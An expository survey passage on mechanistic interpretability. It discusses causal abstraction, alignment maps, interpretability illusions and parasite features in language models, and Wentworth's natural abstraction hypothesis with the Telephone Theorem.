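Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if we allow any map, a match is almost uninformative. There is no principled way to choose a limit in between.

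The simplest response is to use only linear maps, as most researchers already do. A rotation can't store a large table of answers, because it applies the same transformation to every input and has few adjustable numbers (only 120 in a layer with sixteen units). Another reason to prefer linear maps is that each layer of a network starts with weighted sums, so it can easily use information that is encoded linearly.

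The Pythia experiments provide some support for this. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the indirect object task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet achieved almost perfect IIA throughout training, even before that point. The IIA of linear maps roughly tracked the model's own performance and came close to 100 percent only when the model was fully trained. The linear map is therefore clearly a better test of whether a network has learned something.

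Sutter and colleagues say this result makes them intuitively inclined to believe the model represents the variable linearly, but they can't justify the inference formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may be able to learn some of the task. A method that assumes representations are linear also can't test whether they are.

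Neuroscientists similarly disagree about the linear maps they use to compare brain activity with computational models. According to Geiger and colleagues, some think these maps may be too permissive, and others think they may be too restrictive. Linear maps can also produce misleading matches.

### Weighing complexity against accuracy

Instead of banning complicated maps, we could count their complexity against them. Researchers who used probes had the same problem. A powerful probe can predict almost any property from a network's activations, but it may have memorised the answers or worked them out itself. Sutter and colleagues list several of the solutions that researchers proposed:

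- John Hewitt and Percy Liang controlled for how much a probe can memorise. They trained the same kind of probe to predict arbitrary labels, and gave it credit only for doing better on the real ones.
- Tiago Pimentel and co-workers measured the accuracy that probes achieve at each level of complexity, and reported the whole trade-off instead of a single score.
- Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured the description length, which is how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe makes the message longer.

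We can apply the same ideas to alignment maps, for example by learning a map for a network with random weights and using its IIA as a baseline. In the Pythia experiments, an eight-layer RevNet map would not beat this baseline, because it does just as well on a random model as on a trained one.

We could also ask how complicated a map has to be to reach a given IIA. In the 410-million-parameter model, near-perfect alignment at first needed a RevNet with four to eight layers, but later in training two layers were enough, and then one. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to find, which we couldn't tell from the IIA of any single map.

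But we can't tell from these measurements which map to believe. Suppose a linear map has an IIA of 90 percent and a two-layer RevNet has an IIA of 100 percent. The RevNet may have found a variable that the network encodes slightly non-linearly, or it may have learned the last ten percentage points itself. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how much extra accuracy would justify an extra layer. That depends on how complicated the network's own representations are, which is what we were trying to find out. Researchers who worked on probing never agreed on an answer.

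Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to decide case by case. If they have good reason to think a particular feature is linear, they should use linear maps. Otherwise, they may have to accept a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

### Judging a match by its predictions

A third response is to ask what the match is for. Geiger and colleagues argue that we could hardly ask for more than a perfect match if we only wanted to explain one network, at one time, on a fixed set of inputs and outputs. But we almost always want more. We see a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases, and we may also want to predict what it will do after further training. Most tasks, such as summarising a text, are also too open-ended for anyone to list all the inputs.

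Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can solve hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she really compares the two objects in each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. We could not predict this from a lookup table for shapes and faces. They expect an algorithm to support such predictions only if we find it in variables that the system itself uses, so that new inputs set those variables correctly.

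They also cite experiments by Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. These variables helped predict whether a model would correctly answer new versions of a question, such as one about prices in Turkish lira.

The theorem does not rule out this response. Its proof constructs a map for a known set of inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Their result with unfamiliar names is what we would expect if the learned maps had overfitted too. Similarly, in the earlier experiments with Alpaca, only the trained model's alignments still held when the prompt changed.

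A map has to do well on inputs that differ systematically from the ones used to learn it. Testing it on held-out examples of the same kind is not enough, because in most of the new experiments the maps did well on such examples even when the network's weights were random. The researchers don't know why these maps generalise so well.

### A match that fails on the next input

A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, shows that a perfect match can still give the wrong explanation. Its example is a model with two inputs that always have the same value. Only one of them causes the output, but the usual definitions also accept a simple model in which the other one does.

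For example, suppose a network has inputs X₁ and X₂, a middle variable that copies X₁, and an output that copies the middle variable. The simple model has one input, a middle variable that copies it, and an output that copies the middle variable. We match the simple model's input to X₂. If the only possible inputs to the network are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two models always agree, even when we fix the middle variable in both to 0 or 1. But on the input (0, 1), the simple model outputs 1 and the network outputs 0.

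In the comments, a reader and the post's author extend this to a general argument. Suppose an abstraction holds for a network on n inputs. We can always imagine a second network that does exactly the same thing on those inputs but something different on one more, where the abstraction fails. No test on the first n inputs could reveal this failure.

The hand-built equality network is a real example. If its inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, the pair-by-pair algorithm matches it on all 1.6 billion combinations, including under swaps. If we also allow 200, the match fails because the network gives the wrong answer when the numbers in one pair differ by 1 and those in the other differ by 200.

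The post's author doesn't find the general argument surprising, because no finite set of tests can guarantee anything about new inputs without further assumptions. The author thinks interpretability researchers should work out what those assumptions are. As one possibility, Geiger and colleagues suggest that networks that learn to generalise may tend to find short, general solutions, much like the algorithms people think of. If so, a simple algorithm that fits the tested inputs is more likely to fit new ones. They cite suggestive evidence that networks start to generalise around when algorithmic structure appears in their hidden layers. But this is a claim about how networks learn, so it doesn't follow from the definition of abstraction.

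The author mainly objects that the simple model is wrong about the mechanism even on inputs where it predicts correctly. Another commenter suggests that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold, here X₁ = X₂. The author agrees that this would prevent false predictions but replies that the explanation would still not be good, since the model would still attribute the output to X₂.

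We can't tell from a failed prediction whether we had the wrong mechanism or the right mechanism with a limited range, which is a problem for the view that we should judge a match by its predictions. In the puzzle, the new input exposes a mistake about the cause, but if the two inputs never differ, that mistake will never lead to a failed prediction. In the equality network, the algorithm correctly describes the network as comparing each pair, and the new input only shows that the network combines the results imprecisely.

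We could still find the mistake by changing X₁ and X₂ separately. But this would put the model in a state that no normal input produces, and such tests can also reject a correct description, as happened with the equality network when we forced h₁ and h₂ to 0.5.

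## Can a network pass the test for an algorithm it does not run?

A rotation cannot store a large table of answers, so researchers who use only rotations avoid the problem with arbitrary alignment maps. But even with simple maps, a network can match several algorithms equally well. A swap can also produce the predicted answer by a route the network does not normally use.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

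*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. The first has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

One search started from the network. The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept every reading that fitted the neuron's activations. The circuits had 45,543 complete readings in total, an average of 536 each.

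The other search started from algorithms. The researchers built XOR from simpler gates in two different ways, then looked for groups of neurons that could act as each gate. They found 159 assignments of neurons to gates with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm.

Another of their XOR networks shows where some of these explanations come from. One of its circuits has four hidden neurons and 24 readings. The first neuron's activation has three levels, depending on whether neither, one or both inputs are 1. The neuron computes "not both" if we group the levels for neither and one, and "neither" if we group the levels for one and both.

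The output neuron is ambiguous for a different reason. In one set of readings, it receives two signals, a and b:

| Input | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both "not a" and "b and not a" fit all four rows. They disagree only when both signals are 0, which never happens on a normal input. An interchange intervention could produce this case by copying a from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1). The search that started from circuits did not include such interventions, so many of its 45,543 readings might fail them. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss because they passed every interchange intervention.

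The researchers repeated both searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

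Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But nobody can check whether it holds for a large model, because the exhaustive search can't be run at that scale. The largest network in the study, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the whole network has any valid circuit, it has at least that many.

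### When is it harmless to have several explanations?

Two explanations need not conflict. One algorithm may be an abstraction of the other. For example, removing a variable from one of the two best algorithms for Alpaca's price task gives the other. Both algorithms may also simplify the same detailed description. For example, the neuron that we could read as "not both" or "neither" tracks how many inputs are 1, and each reading keeps part of that information.

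*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tries to exclude such cases by specifying what the explanation is for and how it may simplify the network. It counts two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second condition seems to count some compatible explanations as incompatible, since a network could run the same algorithm in two places and both explanations would be true.

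The difference matters when two explanations make different predictions. In the hand-built equality network, h₁ and h₂ can be said to record whether the first two inputs differ, but we could also say they record whether those inputs add up to an odd number, and likewise for the second pair. These are equivalent on binary inputs, so both accounts have an IIA of 100 percent. On the input (2, 0, 1, 0), however, the two algorithms disagree. The comparing algorithm answers "true" because both pairs differ, while the other answers "false" because the first pair has an even sum and the second an odd one. The network outputs 0, which means "true", as the comparing algorithm predicts.

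More swaps on binary inputs would never have revealed this. Preferring simpler explanations may not help either. The researchers could not use simplicity to single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more node.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same mechanics with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian equations, which posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network on familiar inputs could similarly accept any explanation that works.

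### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

If many descriptions fit one network, we need a way to tell whether two of them are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, "the two inputs differ" and "the two inputs have an odd sum" are equivalent for binary inputs, but not if an input can also be 2.

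The researchers turn this into a test that compares two networks without anyone having to say what algorithm either of them runs:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that do not contribute to the behaviour. The variants should keep the original's interpretation.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of one variant into those of another.
3. Count how often two variants of the same network are closer to each other than to the other network.

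If the two networks share an interpretation, variants of the same network should be closer only about half the time. If f is the share of comparisons in which they are closer, the score, which the paper calls congruity, is

1 − |2f − 1|

This is 1 when f is one half, and 0 when variants of the same network are always closer.

The researchers checked the test on transformers they built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six algorithms, four that sort the list first and two that rely on counting. With 100 variants of each, congruity was high between networks that ran the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So the score can also show that two different algorithms are broadly similar.

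They then tested language models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. It was high between a model with 160 million parameters and one with 2.8 billion, so researchers might be able to study the small model and apply the results to the large one.

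The paper also tests whether GPT-2 predicts the next word in the same way as it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all words, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar.

The distance between two interpretations is the farthest an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on this distance based on how similar the networks' activations are. The upper bound also grows with the variety of networks that implement each interpretation. If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, similar activations are only weak evidence that it is close to another interpretation.

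A practical weakness of the test is that running it requires knowing which components can safely be changed. For indirect object identification, the researchers took this from published circuits, but for parts of speech they had to find GPT-2's circuit themselves. If many circuits can explain the same behaviour, the choice of circuit might affect the score. A high score also shows only that two networks work alike, not whether a proposed account of either one is right.

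### A swap that works through a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way for a swap to succeed even though the network does not use the activations in question. Their toy example is a network that copies its input, x, using three hidden units:

- H₁ = x
- H₂ = 0
- H₃ = x
- Output = 0 × H₁ + 2 × H₂ + 1 × H₃

The value travels through H₃. H₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, and H₂ could change the output but is always 0.

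Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We swap only the component along the direction halfway between H₁ and H₂. The two runs differ by 4 in H₁ and 0 in H₂, and the swap splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each unit to give (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as we would expect if this direction carried the input's value.

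For a swap to work, the activations along the chosen direction must differ between the two inputs, and changing them must affect the output. A single direction can get these properties from two unrelated sources:

v_illusory = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Here H₁ is the disconnected direction and H₂ is the dormant one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rewards any direction that produces the right outputs, so it can find combinations like this by itself.

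Makelov and colleagues expect them to be common in the MLP layers of transformers. These layers have many hidden units, and the weights that follow reduce them to a much shorter vector, which leaves many directions with no effect on the rest of the network. Using DAS in GPT-2, the researchers found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the indirect object task. According to an earlier analysis of the circuit, that layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

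Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in factual recall, and it may explain a puzzle about editing facts. Researchers can change what a model says about, for example, a landmark's location by making a small change to the weights of one layer, even a layer that does not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit could also work by activating a dormant pathway.

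We could instead describe these layers as containing two directions that both carry the information but normally cancel out. The swap changes only one of them, so that direction's effect becomes visible. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but find it implausible as a general account, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

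### Is it a fault to use directions the network ignores?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They mainly criticize the test Makelov and colleagues used to detect them. The test splits a direction into a part that has no effect on the next layer and a part that does, then repeats the swap with only the second part. If the effect mostly disappears, the direction counts as illusory.

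Wu and colleagues apply this test to H₃, the unit that actually carries the value. The output depends on 2H₂ + H₃, so raising H₃ by 2 and lowering H₂ by 1 leaves it unchanged. H₃ overlaps with this direction of change. If we remove the overlap, a swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so 80 percent of the effect is lost and the test wrongly rejects H₃.

The same calculation gives 2.6 for the direction between H₁ and H₂, so the illusory direction scores better on the test than H₃. The original code also stretched the remaining part to a standard length before swapping. Wu and colleagues say that this would make the problem worse, but in the toy network it lessens the problem, because both directions then give an output of exactly 5. With or without this step, the test does not pick out H₃, partly because the toy network has a single output. The test may be more useful in a real network.

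A network's earlier layers determine the directions in which its activations vary, and later layers need not respond to all of that variation. A direction that faithfully represents a variable will therefore usually overlap with directions that the next layer ignores. We can also describe some computations in several ways. If a network computes x − x + x, we can describe either the first x or the last x as carrying the input to the output.

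Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. GPT-2 completed 91.6 percent of the sentences correctly, but swaps along the MLP directions had an IIA of 0 to 4.2 percent. Most researchers using DAS would conclude from such a low IIA that they had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the swaps narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the two names. The swaps evidently shifted these scores but usually did not change the answer.

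The reply shows that overlap with ignored directions is not a fault in itself, but it is less convincing as a defence of the swap in the toy example. We can delete H₁ and H₂ and the network will still copy every input perfectly. An account in which the value passes through them is therefore right about what the swap does but wrong about how the network normally works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that much of the dispute is over whether the goal is to explain the network's normal workings or to predict and control its output, and the direction is useful for the second goal.

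### Parasite features

The spurious direction in the toy network depends on a unit that is always zero. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a spurious direction can also arise from directions that a network normally uses, if an alignment map joins two unrelated ones.

They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so it continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They then add one neuron to a middle layer. The neuron is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. Nothing else in the model uses its value, so the new model behaves like the old one on every input.

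Now consider the absurd hypothesis that gender controls the verb, so that a man "is" next to the counter but a woman "are". To see how this could pass, suppose the layer also has a direction for grammatical number, with a value of −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones. The verb is plural whenever this value is above zero. The activations for gender and number are then:

- "the man": (−1, −0.5)
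- "the woman": (1, −0.5)

We take "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, and swap only the component along the diagonal between the two axes. The subjects differ by 2 in gender and not at all in number. The swap splits this difference equally between the two values, so the base becomes (0, 0.5). Its number value is now positive, and the model outputs "are". With "the woman" as the base, the swap gives (0, −1.5), and the model outputs "is". Both outputs fit the hypothesis, although gender has no effect on the verb in this model.

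Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It requires a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction, which changes the output in the desired way. The two directions must be causally independent in the network's normal operation. Sutter and colleagues don't define this independence exactly, but suggest that it should hold if the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the other steers the output.

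An added neuron is artificial, but a real language model may well have a direction for gender, because it has to predict "he" or "she". A parasite can get its information from that direction even if the model uses it for pronouns, as long as it is irrelevant to the verb.

### Why linear maps make this easier

The example used a rotation, which has to read and write along the same direction. A general linear map can use different ones. If r is the direction it reads and w is the direction it writes, a swap of one coordinate gives

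h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

For a rotation, r and w are equal, but a general invertible linear map only needs r · w = 1, so it can read the gender neuron and make the resulting change in number as large as needed.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can find a perfect parasite feature if the two directions exist, are not parallel, and satisfy

gap / spread > (max + t) / 2d

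Here t is how far the activations must move past zero along the steering direction to guarantee the output, and d is how far each group lies from zero along the discriminative direction. Max is the largest normal value along the steering direction, and gap is the smallest distance between a normal value and the threshold t. Spread is the largest difference between two members of the same group along the discriminative direction. The condition is easiest to meet when each group is tightly clustered and the two groups are far apart. Networks often have activations like this, as the trained equality network did for its verdicts.

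Rotations can't amplify a difference, so they need a larger separation, with d greater than max + t. The variation within each group must also stay below a limit. The gender example meets these conditions, so restricting the search to rotations makes parasites rarer but does not exclude them.

### Parasites in real language models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates all the activations, then stretches the plane formed by two coordinates, and swaps one of those coordinates.

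They first tried to make gender control verb number in Pythia-1B, training on 400 pairs of sentences and testing on 50 others. The new maps had strong effects in many layers and did better than rotations. The same was true in Qwen2-1.5B, where the best swap with the new maps raised the odds of the intended verb form over the other about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the new maps raised the odds about 12-fold and rotations about 13-fold. The researchers suggest that rotations may be finding parasites in that model too.

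This result would not mislead anyone by itself, because nobody believes that gender controls verb number in English. We could also reject the hypothesis without looking inside the model, since the model produces "the woman is" without any intervention.

The other experiment concerns a hypothesis that people do take seriously, that Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for the carry in addition. When we add 27 and 64, we carry a one from 7 + 4 and get 91. If Llama has a carry variable, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 81. Llama gets over 99 percent of two-digit additions right, so its normal behaviour is consistent with the hypothesis. Earlier searches with rotations had little success finding the carry, but the slightly more flexible maps, trained on 34,400 pairs, succeeded on unseen problems.

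A third experiment tested whether a parasite would still work with new words. The researchers gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map that made "positive" more likely when the source was about entertainment, and "negative" more likely when it was about food. On nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, swaps between the two topics increased the probability of the intended answer relative to the other answer by a factor of 37 on average. Good performance on unfamiliar words is therefore not enough to show that a feature is genuine.

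Sutter and colleagues speculate that other methods have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, might combine a discriminative direction and a steering direction into one feature.

### Activations the network never produces

One possible defence is to check whether a swap leaves the network in a state that it could have reached normally. In the toy network, the activations normally always have the form (x, 0, x), so (3, 2, 1) is abnormal. In earlier work described by Sutter and colleagues, Satchel Grant and others distinguished two kinds of departure from the normal range. Harmless departures occur in directions that later layers ignore, while pernicious ones activate representations that the network would not otherwise use. In the toy example, the change to H₁ is harmless and the change to H₂ is pernicious.

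An unusual state does not always mean the explanation is wrong. In the earlier puzzle about two inputs that always agree, only an unusual state could show which of them mattered.

A parasite can also leave the network in a normal state. Suppose that in the gender example we use a linear map that reads the gender neuron and writes along (1, 0.5). Swapping "the woman" into "the man" adds twice this direction, so (−1, −0.5) becomes (1, 0.5). These are exactly the activations for "the women", which neither of the two inputs would produce, and the model outputs "are". The reverse swap gives (−1, −1.5), which is further into the singular region than any normal subject, so a check on the range of activations would catch the parasite only for this reverse swap.

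### Checks beyond the accuracy of swaps

Sutter and colleagues used three further checks on the carry feature, each of which could also help researchers with other proposed variables.

The researchers measured how the output changes across the plane that the alignment map had found. For each point, they moved the activations of some addition problem there and recorded the answer. Problems with and without a carry formed separate clusters along one diagonal, but moving along this diagonal did not change the answer. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they moved along the other diagonal. For a genuine feature, the direction that separates the inputs should align with the direction that changes the output. When they repeated the test on subject-verb agreement, which is a genuine feature, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that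 produces plural ones. This check can detect a map that joins unrelated directions, though it is easiest to use when the feature fits in a plane.

They also removed the plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing a random plane left it at about 99.1 percent. If the plane held a variable that Llama needed, we would expect a much larger drop. Ablation can therefore show that a feature that is enough to control the answer is not necessary for finding it. The evidence is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, and a network might store the same variable elsewhere.

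The third check was to train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The maps succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time for every number. No sensible algorithm for addition uses the carry to change an answer by 7, so success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses the carry as the hypothesis says. This control can show that a class of maps is too flexible for a particular task, even if we don't know how the network works, but not that the proposed variable is absent. Llama might still represent the carry in a non-linear way that these maps miss.

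Makelov and colleagues recommend evidence that does not come from the same search. They also found a direction for the positions of names in GPT-2's residual stream, the running total that carries information from one layer to the next. They used existing knowledge of the circuit to decide where to look, then confirmed the direction's role with experiments on other parts of the circuit. Such checks can expose a feature that produces the right answer but does not fit the mechanism around it. However, they take a lot of work, and few behaviours have a circuit that researchers understand well enough.

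*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests narrowing down competing explanations by requiring each one to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In the toy network, someone who claims that the value travels through H₁ and H₂ could not justify leaving out H₃, because the output drops to zero without it.

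## Why might different minds learn the same abstractions?

A badly chosen variable can pass the tests of causal abstraction, as when swaps made gender appear to control the form of a verb, so it would help to know in advance which variables to expect. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, we can predict many of them from the structure of the world. In 2021 he divided it into three claims:

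- Abstractability: for most physical systems, only a small summary of the system matters to things far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many kinds of learner find and use roughly the same summaries.

The first two are empirical. Researchers could simulate a realistic system in detail, calculate which information reaches its distant parts, and check whether the result is small and whether people have a word for it. Wentworth considered the third more mathematical and hoped for theorems about which learners find which summaries, though he expected to need experiments to work out what those theorems should be. The early theorems concern only the form of the summaries, and in 2022 he said on AXRP that the mathematics did not yet deal with agents.

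Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) distinguish two often conflated ideas in *Natural Abstractions*. The universality hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are mathematically functions of information that many parts of a system share. Many minds could learn similar abstractions even if this mathematical description of them is wrong.

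### Information at a distance

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A complete description would need several numbers for each one, but someone who wants to predict the pressure can use the gas law PV = nRT, which needs only the volume, the amount of gas and the temperature. If we double the absolute temperature and keep the volume fixed, the pressure doubles, whichever molecules carry the extra energy.

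The other details don't matter at a distance because collisions scramble them. Suppose each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's direction by ten. After twenty collisions, an error of one part in 10²⁰ has grown as large as the direction itself. A molecule of air collides billions of times a second, so even slightly imperfect knowledge of the molecules soon becomes useless for predicting where each one is going. But in a sealed and insulated box, collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume, so these remain predictable.

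In general, f(X) is an abstraction of a system X if it contains everything about X that helps to predict distant things. For every Y far away from X,

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

"Far away" here means that many layers of noisy variables lie in between. On AXRP, Wentworth described nested spheres around X in space and time. Physical influences travel locally, so anything that gets from X to the outside must pass through each sphere. A set of variables that separates the inside from the outside in this way is a Markov blanket, and it can have any shape.

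The hypothesis requires f(X) to be small for most systems. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, slides from the Topos Institute, Wentworth lists the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how strongly variables are related in each of several independent ways. The first three are about 598,000, 121 and 0.19, so one or two numbers summarise nearly the whole relationship. One example cannot show that most systems are like this. He also argues more broadly that science could not work otherwise. An experimenter who wants a sled on a slope to reach the same speed every time has to control perhaps a dozen variables and can ignore billions of others.

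### The Telephone Theorem

In the children's game of Telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and errors accumulate. Wentworth's post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) treats the world as such a game, with each Markov blanket as a message. Suppose the original message is two random bits, and every player passes on the first bit exactly but gets the second wrong 10 percent of the time.

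| Times passed on | Chance that the second bit is right | Information about the original message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 bits |
| 1 | 90% | 1.53 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 1.08 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 1.01 bits |
| 20 | 51% | 1.00 bits |

The second bit disappears, while the first survives intact. The theorem covers any chain M₀, M₁, M₂, … in which each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The variables must be either discrete or continuous with a probability density. Functions f₁, f₂, … then exist with two properties:

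- P(M₀ | Mₜ) = P(M₀ | fₜ(Mₜ)), so fₜ(Mₜ) contains everything in message t that helps to predict the original.
- fₜ(Mₜ) converges as t grows, so very distant messages all carry practically the same summary.

We can take fₜ(Mₜ) to be a player's best guess, the probabilities they should assign to each possible original message. In the example, these probabilities approach certainty about the first bit and fifty-fifty about the second. Jenner and colleagues wrote out the first full proof, which relies on mutual information. I(M₀; Mₜ) cannot increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it has to level off. Once it has, later messages keep almost all the information about the original that message t contains, and all of them lead to nearly the same guess.

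The theorem's result that information is either lost or perfectly conserved holds only in the limit, a condition people often leave out when they summarise it. If only the first player makes mistakes, some of the information about the second bit is lost at the first step and the rest survives, so the bit stays 90 percent reliable forever. The limit can also take many steps to approach. If each player got the second bit wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, it would still be 91 percent reliable after 100 players.

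The theorem is much weaker than the abstractability claim. A chain that copies every message perfectly also satisfies the theorem, and its summary is as large as the original. On AXRP, Wentworth said that most information is "presumably" not conserved so well. That is plausible because the world is noisy and chaotic, but it does not follow from the theorem.

The abstraction also depends on which chain we follow. The podcast discusses a house with one antenna that beams out *The Simpsons* and another that beams out the residents' heart rates. A chain of regions along the first beam conserves the episode, and a chain along the second conserves the heart rates.

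### Small summaries and exponential families

Even if a summary is small, the rest of the system may be hard to describe. Wentworth gives the example of a chair made of many small patches of wood. With 100 patches and ten possible states for each, a full table of probabilities would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. He needed a more compact description before he could calculate abstractions in practice.

In the 1930s, Koopman, Pitman and Darmois found one for repeated independent measurements. Suppose a summary of fixed size contains everything the measurements reveal about an unknown parameter, however many measurements there are. Under some technical conditions, their distribution must then belong to the exponential family, in which the data and the parameter interact only through a sum inside an exponential. The velocities of the molecules in a simple gas are an example:

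P(v₁, …, vₙ | T) = (1/Z(T)) exp(−(1/kT) Σ ½mvᵢ²)

Here T is the temperature, m is the mass of a molecule, k is a constant, and Z(T) makes the probabilities add up to 1. We need only the total kinetic energy to estimate the temperature from the velocities, whether there are ten molecules or 10²². The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no such summary, so we would have to store every measurement to keep all the information about its centre.

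Wentworth's generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem allows the variables to depend on each other sparsely, meaning that their joint distribution is a product of factors that each involve only a few variables. If a low-dimensional summary contains all the information about the parameters, then all but a small number of these factors have the exponential form. The theorem has to allow exceptions. For example, if a single molecule in the gas follows some other distribution, the total energy of the remaining molecules, together with that molecule's velocity, is still a small summary, but the molecule's own factor may not have the exponential form.

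Because the theorem assumes that a small summary exists, it provides no evidence that real systems have one. Wentworth hoped to apply it to the information that many parts of a system share, which would have shown that natural abstractions lead to exponential-family distributions. The proof turned out to be wrong, and he told Jenner and colleagues that he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the statement was wrong too.

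### Information that many parts share

To use the Telephone Theorem, we have to choose a chain of blankets. With the redundant information hypothesis, we avoid this choice by looking for information that appears in many parts of a system. For example, we can work out how fast a gear is turning from the average motion of the atoms in any small patch, given the patch's distance from the axis. The velocity of a single atom is not redundant in this way, because we cannot work it out from a patch on the other side of the gear.

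Wentworth first defined redundancy through resampling. We start with values for the variables X₁ to Xₙ, pick one variable at random, and replace its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others. We repeat this many times. The redundant information is whatever information about the original values remains in the final ones.

Suppose each of three variables consists of a shared bit, which is the same in all three, and a private bit of its own. When we resample the first variable given the other two, its shared bit stays the same because the other two determine it, while its private bit is random. After we resample all three, the shared bit is the only information left from their original values.

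The definition works less well when the copies are imperfect. Suppose we again pick one of two coins, which land heads 90 and 10 percent of the time, but now flip it 100 times. We can then tell almost certainly which coin we picked, and even twenty flips would usually be enough. But if we resample for long enough, a series of unlikely draws will eventually turn a set that is mostly heads into one that is mostly tails, so the flips contain no redundant information by the exact definition.

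In practice, this would take an extremely long time, because the flips would have to pass through an even split, which either coin produces less than once in 10²³ sets of 100 flips. A usable definition therefore has to consider how slowly the information disappears. Jenner and colleagues point out that statisticians already use essentially the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, though they usually want the original values to disappear quickly.

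Wentworth later proposed a second definition, based on latent variables. A minimal latent makes all the parts of a system independent of each other once we know it, and contains no more information about them than any other latent that does this. For the 100 flips, the identity of the coin fits this description almost exactly. All the parts except one, taken together, also form a latent that makes everything independent, because once we know them, nothing uncertain is left for the last part to depend on. The minimal latent can therefore contain only information that is available without the last part. The same is true whichever part we leave out, so the information is redundant and remains when we resample any single part.

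A similar argument links redundancy to the Telephone Theorem. If a chain conserves a quantity, every distant message contains it, so resampling one variable should not remove that quantity. Jenner and colleagues find it promising that both ideas lead to redundant information, but they consider both arguments informal sketches.

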